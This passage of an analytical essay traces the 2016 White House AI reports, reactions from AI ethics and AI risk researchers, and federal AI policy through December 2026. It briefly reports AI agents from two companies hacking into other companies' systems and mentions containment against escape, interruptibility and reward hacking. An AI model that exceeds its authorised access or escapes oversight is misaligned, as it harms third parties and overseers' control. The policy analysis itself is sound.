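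The strategy ends with a paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The task force wrote that AI systems "may eventually become capable of 'recursive self-improvement'", meaning that they would make substantial changes to their own software. It called for research on four topics:

- Systems that monitor themselves to check that their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals.
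- Ways of confining a system while people evaluate it, so that it can't get out before they know whether it is safe.
- Value learning, in which a system infers what its users want, as Bostrom had proposed to OSTP.
- Values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

The fourth is the hardest. Suppose a warehouse system must fill orders quickly without ever endangering workers, and it can rewrite its own planning software. A new version without the safety rule would fill orders faster. The designers want proof that no rewrite will ever drop the rule, even when later, smarter versions do the rewriting. MIRI had been working on this and had run into an obstacle in mathematical logic. Roughly, a consistent set of rules for proving things can't be used to prove that its own proofs are always right, so a program can't easily verify the reasoning of a successor that reasons in the same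 way.

The plan therefore goes further on this subject than the October report. The committee supported long-term research in general terms, while the task force named four topics, three of which have little purpose unless very capable or self-modifying systems are a real possibility. Matheny's background may help explain the difference, though nobody has published who drafted the paragraph.

The passage is only one paragraph long. The task force did not estimate how likely such systems were, mention extinction, or allocate any money to the four topics. The plan's two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for coordinating AI research across agencies and to study the AI workforce. Agencies could now cite a White House document in support of funding value learning, but no agency was required to fund it.

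### Obama's interview with *Wired*

President Obama gave his own view in a conversation that *Wired* published online on 12 October, the day both documents came out. He was guest-editing the magazine's November issue. According to MIT News, he chose to talk about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and *Wired*'s editor, Scott Dadich, moderated.

Obama thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats, as MIRI reported. But he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was coming. If it took three decades or five, he said, our children or grandchildren would "see it coming and figure it out". His case for monitoring is clearer than the subcommittee's and more optimistic, since it assumes that the signs will be obvious and will leave enough time to act.

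Obama also said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who were worried about superintelligent machines. He didn't say when, so the remark can't confirm Musk's account of their private meeting in 2015, but it makes it more believable that Musk had raised the subject with him.

Obama said that most people were worrying about their jobs, not about a singularity, according to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016). He wanted the government to be "involved a little bit more" in AI because, he said, the technology might put "certain people or certain groups" at a disadvantage.

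## Reactions to the report and each community's access to government by the end of 2016

The October report gave fairness half a chapter and advised that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Even so, AI risk researchers initially seemed happier with it than AI ethics researchers did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was pleased, while Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had helped to organise the workshops, published a complaint in *Nature* the same week.

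### "Very promising"

MIRI called the result "very promising" and found the recommendations on general AI reasonable. It quoted the whole passage on superintelligence in its blog post, including the verdict of "little impact", and did not dispute it.

MIRI's Nate Soares had advised OSTP against broad regulation and asked for technical research, and the NSTC's Committee on Technology proposed no such regulation and spoke well of long-term research. MIRI also noted that the subcommittee had discussed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and cited a paper on failed AI predictions that MIRI regarded as its own. MIRI hoped for a more "sustained conversation" among researchers, so it probably valued the report mostly as a sign that the subject was respectable.

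The institute may have been a little generous in praising the government for recommending investment in "research on longer-term capabilities", because that phrase is in the introduction and not in any of the 23 numbered recommendations. Recommendation 13 supports basic and long-term AI research in general, and an agency could follow it by funding only work that makes AI more capable. The research plan offered more to AI risk researchers, but the Computing Community Consortium (2016) observed the following week that the plan had received less press.

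### The "blind spot" article

Crawford and Calo mentioned the October report only as the product of the workshops and did not review it. They criticized the whole field for having no agreed method of measuring what AI systems do to people over time, even though hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using them. They described three existing approaches to the social effects of AI and thought all three were useful but not enough, even together.

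They called one approach "deploy and comply", in which a company releases a product and then does whatever the law, industry practice or an angry public requires. Google changed its photo software after the "gorilla" labels, for example, and Facebook made an exception to its ban on images of nude children for a famous photograph from the Vietnam War. The company fixes the case that people noticed but remains fairly free to try out other systems on the public.

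In another approach, called "values in design", developers ask likely users what matters to them, such as privacy, and build the product accordingly. Crawford and Calo wanted AI developers to do more of this. But developers who use this approach usually assume that the system will be built, so it does little to help a court decide whether to have one.

The last approach was thought experiments, a category in which Crawford and Calo put both superintelligence and the trolley problem. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. Commentators had applied this to driverless cars that must choose whom to hit. Crawford and Calo objected that it leaves out larger questions, such as whether money spent on driverless cars would do more good in public transport and how safe the cars should be before they go on the road.

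That objection works well against the trolley problem but less well against fears of superintelligence. The trolley problem asks what someone should do in an imaginary case, which nobody has to believe will happen. Nick Bostrom, however, was predicting how very capable machines would behave. He might be wrong, but showing this would require an argument about machines, which Crawford and Calo did not offer.

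They also listed a "red button" for stopping AI systems as an example of Google's deploy-and-comply approach, citing Orseau and Armstrong's research on interruptibility. No law or scandal had forced this research on Google. A hospital would also want to be able to stop its software, so the red button was a poor example to use against people worried about the long term.

### Social-systems analysis and the asthma patients

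Crawford and Calo proposed a fourth approach, "social-systems analysis", which would consider "all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties" as a system is conceived, designed, used and regulated. Computer scientists would work with people from fields such as law, sociology, philosophy and anthropology. They would begin by asking how differences in wealth, information and basic services affect the data from which a system learns.

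One of their examples is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but treated patients with asthma as safe to send home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so few of them appeared in the records as needing further care.

Some invented figures show how the mistake arises. Suppose that 20 of every 100 asthma patients would develop complications on an ordinary ward, but only 5 do because doctors treat them in intensive care. Of every 100 other patients, 10 develop complications. A program trained on these records will predict that asthma patients face half the risk of other patients. If doctors then send the asthma patients home, at least 20 in 100 will probably develop complications.

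The usual check on a trained model would not reveal this problem, because the developer takes the test set from the same records, in which asthma patients also did well. The program's predictions are accurate until somebody acts on them. A social-systems analyst would ask how the hospital's guidelines and patients' insurance had affected the records, and would have a good chance of finding the problem before that happens.

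The researchers who found the asthma problem used a more technical method. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and his colleagues wrote in 2015 that one early model had been simple enough for people to read. Its rule about asthma looked wrong, medical experts explained it, and the researchers decided not to use their more accurate but unreadable model on patients. Understanding the problem required both interpretability, which the AI subcommittee also wanted, and knowledge of how the hospital treated asthma.

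Crawford and Calo's other main example was software that Chicago's police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had just found that the software made those people more likely to attract police attention but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted analysts to consult residents and to ask whether the police used similar methods to predict misconduct by officers. Rayid Ghani, whose centre had built such a system, had spoken at the Washington workshop in June.

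The proposal's weakness is its breadth. Nobody can consider every effect on everyone, and Crawford and Calo did not say where an analyst should stop or how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain. An official with only days to approve a contract would need something much shorter. But their approach does include the question of whether anyone should build the system at all, which the October report hardly discussed.

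### Reviews from Edinburgh and Oxford

Alan Bundy, a senior AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, liked the report better. In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, Bundy (2017) recommended it as a balanced account and thought it had "wisely" ignored worries about the singularity, though the committee had discussed them for about a page before setting them aside. Bundy accepted the report's argument that the immediate policies should be the same whether or not those worries were justified, and saw no sign that progress towards general AI would improve.

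Bundy criticized the subcommittee for avoiding the harder questions or passing them to somebody else. Doctors are responsible for their decisions, so they can't accept a machine's diagnosis without an explanation, and he found no discussion of how to provide one. That is a bit harsh, since the subcommittee had called for research on interpretability. His criticism about privacy was stronger, because the subcommittee mentioned consumer privacy only in passing and did not discuss the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collect. He also worried that AI would destroy jobs, including professional ones, faster than society could adjust, and that a period of mass unemployment might follow even if new jobs eventually appeared.

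In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017), five researchers at the University of Oxford compared the October report with two European documents from the same year. They found that the European documents went further in proposing new institutions. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted a European agency for robotics and AI and a register of smart robots. The science committee of Britain's House of Commons wanted a permanent commission on AI. The White House proposed nothing similar and preferred to fit AI into existing rules, but it was the only one of the three with a detailed research strategy.

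Cath and colleagues thought the Americans left too much to companies, because an industry that regulates itself tends to favour its own goals. They also saw a risk that relying on ethics training could let a government pass its responsibility on to companies and citizens. They asked who would have the authority to declare a set of data unbiased. The subcommittee had not said, and somebody would have to decide this before an agency could demand unbiased data from a supplier.

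They were more positive about the process, praising the workshops and the request for information for drawing on existing expertise and encouraging public debate. They noted that the British committee, by comparison, appeared to have visited only one AI company, DeepMind. They called the proposed British commission an "excellent suggestion", but they weren't entirely neutral, since all five also worked at the Alan Turing Institute, where the committee wanted the commission to sit.

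### Which officials knew whom

Ed Felten had close professional links to AI ethics researchers. He and six others wrote *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how to check automated decisions. They posted it on 31 March, about a month before he announced the workshops. His co-authors included Solon Barocas, who also helped to write *The AI Now Report*, and David Robinson and Harlan Yu, whose firm Podesta's group had consulted in 2014. The October report cites a study of predictive policing that Robinson co-wrote.

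In the paper, Kroll and colleagues argued against the common view that publishing a program's code will make it accountable. Most people can't read code, and experts often can't tell from it what a program will do. Publishing the rules for choosing tax audits would also help people cheat. They wanted developers to build systems that can prove they followed a fixed rule, and used the US lottery for immigrant visas as an example.

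In a simplified version, the government uses its selection rule and a secret key to calculate a short code before the draw, and publishes only the code. Changing the rule afterwards would be practically certain to produce a different code. The government can later give the rule and the key to an inspector, who repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. It can also use a mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show an applicant that it applied the rule correctly to her case, without revealing the rule.

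This method protects people against an official who changes the rules for someone he dislikes, but not against a bad rule. A lottery that secretly excluded everyone from one city could pass the test if it applied that rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged this and discussed separate methods for detecting discrimination.

The October report does not cite the paper, though it makes a similar suggestion that companies could publish part of a system's design. Cath and colleagues did cite the co-chair's paper when they criticised the report he had overseen. They used it as evidence that governments needed to go beyond the transparency they saw in the report.

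Jason Schultz, a New York University law professor who worked at OSTP in 2016, was another link besides Felten. In 2014 he and Kate Crawford had written an article on how people could challenge decisions that rely on big data. At least one person in the office therefore knew the subject of redress, so its absence from the recommendations is harder to explain as an oversight.

AI risk researchers had an important contact in Jason Matheny. The Future of Humanity Institute listed him as a research associate from 2009 to 2010. In August 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, appointed him director of IARPA (ODNI 2015). He later visited the institute to discuss AI safety and other subjects, and the institute said then that it had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". In 2016 he also gave a talk, *Government-driven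 science and technology*, at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI risk.

The National Science and Technology Council also listed Matheny among the 13 members of the research plan's task force, which he helped lead. Despite his connection to Bostrom's institute, he did not advocate everything that people worried about AI risk wanted. His agency was paying for the brain-mapping project that Gordon Irlam thought the government might need to stop funding.

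Terah Lyons had a different kind of influence, as an adviser to the US chief technology officer and executive secretary of the AI subcommittee. She also helped organise the Washington workshop, co-wrote its report and published the 161 responses with Felten. Few people probably saw more of the process. It is unclear from her known work in 2016 whether she belonged to either the AI ethics or the AI risk community.

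### Counting access

The programmes, the press accounts and the October report's references allow a rough comparison of the two communities:

| Measure | AI ethics researchers | AI risk researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Public workshops they helped to lead, out of 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Known speakers | At least 7 | 2, both on Carnegie Mellon's own day in Pittsburgh |
| Works in the October report's list of 57 references | 4 | 4 |
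| Requests that match one of the 23 recommendations | 2 of AI Now's 8, and 3 more in part | None of Bostrom's 4 research topics |
| Officials with earlier professional ties | Felten and Schultz | Matheny |

Some of these figures depend on how the speakers are classified. The seven ethics speakers are Calo, Crawford, Jack Balkin and Deirdre Mulligan in Seattle, Anupam Datta in Pittsburgh, and Latanya Sweeney and Meredith Whittaker in New York. The two AI risk speakers are Richard Mallah and Dario Amodei, though Amodei might have objected to the label. The count excludes Matheny, who spoke on the public day in Pittsburgh as a government official.

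A match also doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. The two clear matches, on ethics teaching and a more diverse workforce, were already popular ideas. The partial matches are on open data, jobs and evidence of fairness.

The references include four works on fairness and four on AI risk, even though fairness received much more space. The works on fairness are "Machine Bias", Moritz Hardt's essay on false names, Datta's testing method and Robinson's policing study. Those on AI risk are "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the Puerto Rico conference, the survey by Müller and Bostrom and the paper on failed predictions. The National Science and Technology Council used the last three in its discussion of forecasting. It treated AI risk researchers as a source on when general AI might arrive, but left out their main reason for fearing it. The list omits Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but also *The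 AI Now Report* and Barocas and Selbst's paper on discrimination.

### Who was heard, and as what

AI ethics researchers had better access to the meetings. They helped run two of them, had known White House staff since 2014, and had a co-author who led the subcommittee. This access helped them less with the recommendations. AI Now's three unsuccessful requests, on redress, auditors and community design, would all have given outsiders some power over the people using AI. The published documents don't show whether officials disagreed with these requests or found them too difficult.

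The subcommittee quoted Amodei's list of five problems in full but did not give Bostrom's argument similar attention. This suggests that officials listened to AI risk researchers when they used technical language. However, Bostrom's institute had also written to OSTP in technical language, and two of its four topics were on Amodei's list, but the October report doesn't mention its letter. The National Science and Technology Council named only two of the 161 responses, from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch, both in a footnote on autonomous weapons.

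Amodei had other advantages. He worked at Google, he spoke in Pittsburgh, and several other speakers had mentioned his paper. It is impossible to say how much of his success came from talking about engineering and how much from these advantages. The research plan openly discussed machines that improve themselves, which is evidence against the idea that only engineering talk worked. In that case, having a former colleague in charge may have mattered more than the choice of words.

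Universities, scientific societies and companies arguably had more access than either community. Universities co-hosted four of the five workshops, and two scientific bodies co-hosted the fifth. The National Science and Technology Council relied on "the private-sector expert community" for its view that general AI was decades away. The introduction to its report quotes Google's chief executive and describes IBM's as betting the company on AI. Business leaders, technologists and economists asked for more research money, and recommendation 13 supported them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the Washington workshop, had asked for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Recommendation 19 uses nearly the same phrase, although speakers in Pittsburgh had also wanted such a discipline.

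This explanation fits the evidence best and helps to explain the other two. Crawford worked for Microsoft, Whittaker and Amodei for Google, and Calo for the university that hosted the Seattle workshop. Researchers in both communities did better when a large institution backed them. Civil rights organisations, which Podesta's group had met in 2014, co-hosted none of the AI workshops. But "universities and companies" is a broad category whose members wanted different things. Boeing asked for licences and didn't get them, and Whittaker gave a platform to a critic of Google, her employer.

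### A separate report on jobs

Economists inside the White House had better access than any of these groups. Recommendation 15, the only one of the 23 with a deadline, asked for a further report on automation and jobs by the end of 2016. The Executive Office of the President published that report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on 20 December. Staff from five White House offices worked on it, and five senior officials signed it, including Jason Furman, John Holdren and Jeffrey Zients, the director of the National Economic Council.

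The officials gave a range of 9% to 47% for the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two. They noted that closing or shrinking businesses already eliminated about 6% of US jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. Even if 47% of jobs disappeared in ten years, the losses would average about 1.2% every three months. But the comparison is less reassuring if automation eliminates a whole occupation. A cook whose restaurant closes can look for work at another, while a driver may not find another driving job if software replaces drivers everywhere. The Executive Office of the President accepted that much would depend on how fast the jobs were lost and whether the losses fell mainly on a few occupations.

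"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" proposed three strategies: investing in AI, educating people for future jobs, and helping workers who lose theirs. The third included stronger unemployment insurance and a new wage insurance programme, which typically makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Algorithmic bias appears in the summary only as a reason to bring more kinds of people into the AI field.

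The officials wrote in December that most of these policies "would be important regardless of AI-driven automation". The Committee on Technology had made a similar point about superintelligence in October, but it used the point to set the fears aside, while the Executive Office of the President called for "aggressive policy action". The better evidence for the effect on jobs partly justifies the difference. But Furman and his colleagues also already supported much of what they recommended, and they could put it in the report without persuading anyone else.

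The covering letter also changed slightly. In October, Holdren and Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, but in December they and the three other officials called it "unlikely". They didn't explain the change, which may have been only editorial.

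## What became of the report's judgements and proposals, 2017 to December 2026

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2017, 100 days after the October report was published. John Holdren, Megan Smith and Ed Felten left the White House, and OSTP had no confirmed director for almost two years. Crawford and Whittaker (2017) wrote in *AI Now 2017 Symposium* that by July the process they had joined a year earlier had "stalled", and that OSTP was not working on AI policy and, judging by its website, was doing little other work. None of the 23 recommendations was binding, so they could lapse without being repealed. A proposal survived only if Congress, a later administration or a company had its own reasons to take it up.

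### Fairness rules for federal agencies

Recommendation 16 asked agencies to take extra care with AI that helps make important decisions about individuals. Agencies had no binding rules on this for more than seven years. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain that Congress passed a law in 2020 telling the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how agencies operate, to write guidance on reducing bias and "any unintended consequences" in government AI. Two years later OMB still had not written the guidance, and Congress repeated the instruction.

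In October 2022 President Biden's OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a human. The last two are close to the notice and redress that AI Now raised in 2016 and that the October 2016 report left out. But the Blueprint was a white paper with no legal force, so it created no new grounds to sue when software wrongly refused someone a benefit.

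Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and OMB issued them on 28 March 2024. "Rights-impacting" AI significantly affects someone's civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to services. An example is software that helps decide who gets a benefit. "Safety-impacting" AI significantly affects things like human life or critical infrastructure. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow the practices or stop using the AI.

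OMB's definition of AI has no exception for simple systems. It covers even logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a few facts about a person into a probability. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses this method to assess patients' health risks. Much of the software that worried AI ethics researchers in 2016 was no more complicated.

Trump's second administration replaced the rules on 3 April 2025. OMB merged the two categories into "high-impact AI" and kept more of the old rules than one might expect:

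| Safeguard | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use and monitor afterwards | Required | Required |
| Stop using AI that does not comply | Required | Required |
| Look for discrimination and reduce it | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
| Tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | No separate requirement |
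| Offer human review and an appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required, where appropriate |
| Let people opt out | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | No requirement |
| Ask the public for its views | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |

These 2025 rules appear to still be in force in December 2026. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices. They must also have a chief AI officer to check compliance. At least 57 agencies had filled that post by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

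The loss of a separate rule on discrimination matters in a case like the false-name filter, which was about 99.2% accurate overall but flagged 82% of genuine minority users. Under the 2024 rules, an agency using such a filter would have had to look for that difference between groups. Under the 2025 rules, it could test only overall accuracy and miss the difference, unless its assessment of the system's wider effects revealed it. The users wrongly flagged would still have a better chance of an appeal than the October report would have given them.

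The agency still judges its own evidence, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the 2025 rules kept the core requirements on paper, but that it was not yet clear "how faithfully this guidance will be implemented".

Recommendation 16 deserves little credit for all this. Sorelle Friedler and Andrew Selbst trace the rules to civil rights groups and fairness researchers, and their history includes the big data reports of 2014 and May 2016 but not the October report. They aren't neutral, since Friedler helped write both the Blueprint and fairness researchers' 2016 principles, and Selbst co-wrote "Big Data's Disparate Impact". Still, they show that the 2024 rules took provisions directly from the Blueprint, and there is no similar evidence of a link to recommendation 16.

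### Grants to police forces and states

Recommendation 17 was for agencies to review the terms of grants that pay for state and local AI. It has had the least effect of the fairness proposals, although it had the most potential. OMB's rules cover the federal government's own AI, so they would apply to a federal agency that used a risk score like COMPAS but not to Broward County.

Biden's 2023 order led the health and agriculture departments to advise states on using automated systems to run benefit programmes. But in January 2024 seven members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing until it could make sure the money was not paying for discrimination. The department had told them that it lacked complete records of which police forces had spent its grants on such software, which suggests that it had not reviewed the terms of those grants very carefully.

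The department then gave up its best means of doing this. In December 2025 it removed the part of its civil rights rules that had long barred grant recipients from practices with a disparate impact on a racial group, even an unintended one. A police force that takes federal money still may not discriminate on purpose, but Barocas and Selbst were worried mostly about unintentional discrimination.

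The word "bias" has also acquired a second official meaning. Trump's 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treated some efforts to promote diversity as a source of distortion. A federal official who asks for unbiased AI in 2026 may therefore want nearly the opposite of what Crawford wanted in 2016.

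### The AI subcommittee and its successors

Recommendation 10 was that the AI subcommittee should watch for milestones on the way to general AI. The subcommittee continued after its original charter expired. In 2018 the White House set up a more senior Select Committee on AI, and the 2019 update of the research plan still described the subcommittee's job as watching for "important technology milestones". The subcommittee doesn't seem to have published a list of milestones or announced that any had been reached.

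The research plan lasted better. The 2019 update kept its seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry and others outside government. The 2023 update added a ninth, on international collaboration. It also mentioned existential risk from self-modifying general AI, which the 2016 task force had not mentioned.

Under recommendation 12, companies were supposed to volunteer information about their progress. Biden's 2023 order made this compulsory for the largest models. A company had to tell the government if it planned to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and had to share the results of its safety tests. 100,000 chips each doing 10^15 calculations a second would take about 12 days to reach that figure. The 2016 milestones had included neither a numerical threshold nor a duty that applied once it was reached. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his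 first day back in office.

The Commerce Department had meanwhile opened the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the center's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

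Monitoring has also become more secret since 2016, when the subcommittee was supposed to consider reporting to the public. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September 2026.

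On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump and a group of technology executives signed an accord. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is close to the October report's idea of preventing unintended behaviour, and neither addresses harm that a system's owner intends. Hiring software that rejects people from poor neighbourhoods because its owner wants it to would pass the audit. Trump also told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which officials in 2016 had used for a distant possibility.

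Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries, and that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from that date, which would put the deadline at about 12 February 2027. One of the task force's leaders is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

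In early December the six companies in the accord agreed that by 31 December each would set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OSTP, which ran the whole process in 2016, is now one participant among several. Its director, Michael Kratsios, attended the meeting where the companies agreed to this, but the director of national intelligence chairs the task force.

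### What has happened to the 2016 milestones

Researchers had suggested three kinds of sign that general AI was getting close. Two of them have clearly appeared.

| Sign suggested in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | Partly met. AI agents do long and varied work on computers, but no robot is known to do all routine housecleaning as well as a person |
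| Separate methods merge | Met. One type of neural network, the transformer, handles text, images, sound and computer code |
| Researchers solve a technical problem such as transfer learning | Met for language. A model can often pick up a new task from a few examples |

The third began to appear in November 2016, a month after the October report, when Google researchers described a translation system trained on English with Japanese and on English with Korean. It could translate directly between Japanese and Korean without training on any examples of that pair. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt new tasks, including translation and poetry, when given a few examples in its instructions. Dario Amodei was a senior author of the paper describing it.

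Neither event visibly changed federal policy. Friedler and Selbst attribute the flurry of White House activity in 2023 to the public attention that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The government thus reacted to a popular product, about three years after the milestone it had given as an example was more or less reached.

### Time horizons and perplexity

The National Science and Technology Council had also mentioned publications and patents as a way to predict technological progress. That works less well now that companies keep much of their research private. The measures people use today come from outside government.

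METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually do worse as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its time horizon. In simplified form:

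chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and k equal to 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. These are hours of human work, and the model may need only a few minutes.

METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, in the autumn of 2028, but a trend this fast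 could easily change. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and a model that fails half the time still needs a lot of supervision.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are n of them, then:

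perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model has to learn a good deal about mathematics or programming, so lower perplexity tends to go with greater ability.

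On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity as the measure. For example, companies might agree on a private collection of text and require outside approval before anyone goes below a set perplexity on it.

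Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The last objection is serious because a company near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use the computing power for reinforcement learning instead. The model would become more capable while its perplexity stayed the same, and would get more of the kind of training that leads to reward hacking.

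Time horizons are harder to evade in this way because they measure completed work, but METR has to keep writing longer tasks and paying people to do them. Both measures improve on the 2016 milestones in one respect, because an official can see them change from month to month without having to argue about whether a milestone has partly been reached. OpenAI has also proposed what should happen when the number reaches a certain level, which recommendations 10 to 12 left out, but so far this is only a proposal.

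### Is the 20-year forecast failing?

In their covering letter, Holdren and Smith predicted that machines would match and exceed people at more and more tasks, and they were right. They also called it very unlikely that machines would show "broadly-applicable intelligence" comparable to people's within 20 years. Ten years later, that prediction looks much too confident.

In early December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The ARC-AGI-3 test bears more directly on whether AI is "broadly-applicable", because it uses unfamiliar environments that people can work out without instructions. The best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version.

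AI's abilities are still very uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings, faults that a new employee might improve on after a month of criticism.

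Experts now expect general AI much sooner than they used to. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. More recent individual forecasts are often earlier still. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil was on the cautious side of that debate, but even he would probably not call general AI by 2036 "very unlikely".

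These people could be overestimating progress, as Herbert Simon did with computer chess, but recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that AI experts had expected too little progress and professional forecasters had done worse.

If general AI arrives by 2036, that will be strong evidence that Holdren and Smith were badly wrong to call it "very unlikely", though not proof, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Suppose their letter meant a 5% chance, and a rival forecaster in 2016 said 40%. General AI's arrival by 2036 would be eight times as likely on the rival's view as on the letter's. Its absence would be only about 1.6 times as likely on the letter's view as on the rival's (95% against 60%), so Holdren and Smith would deserve only a little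 credit for it.

People will also disagree about whether general AI has arrived unless they agree on a test beforehand. The October report's definition covers the full range of cognitive tasks, so brilliant mathematics alone isn't enough. A fair test might draw 100 desk jobs at random from the government's list of occupations and give one AI system the same instructions and training as a new employee in each. The forecast would have failed if, after six months, managers who didn't know which colleague was the machine rated it at least as good as a typical employee in nearly all 100 jobs. No published result comes close to such a test. Under the letter's looser wording, one could reasonably argue that the forecast has already failed.

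### Who had access after 2016

The AI ethics researchers lost their partner in the White House and founded their own institute. Crawford and Whittaker announced AI Now as a research institute at the July 2017 symposium, with the American Civil Liberties Union as its first partner. In the institute's announcement of its report that October (AI Now Institute, 2017), Whittaker again complained of a tendency to focus on "the distant future". The researchers regained access to government under the Biden administration. Whittaker advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission on AI from 2021, and Friedler was at OSTP when it wrote the Blueprint.

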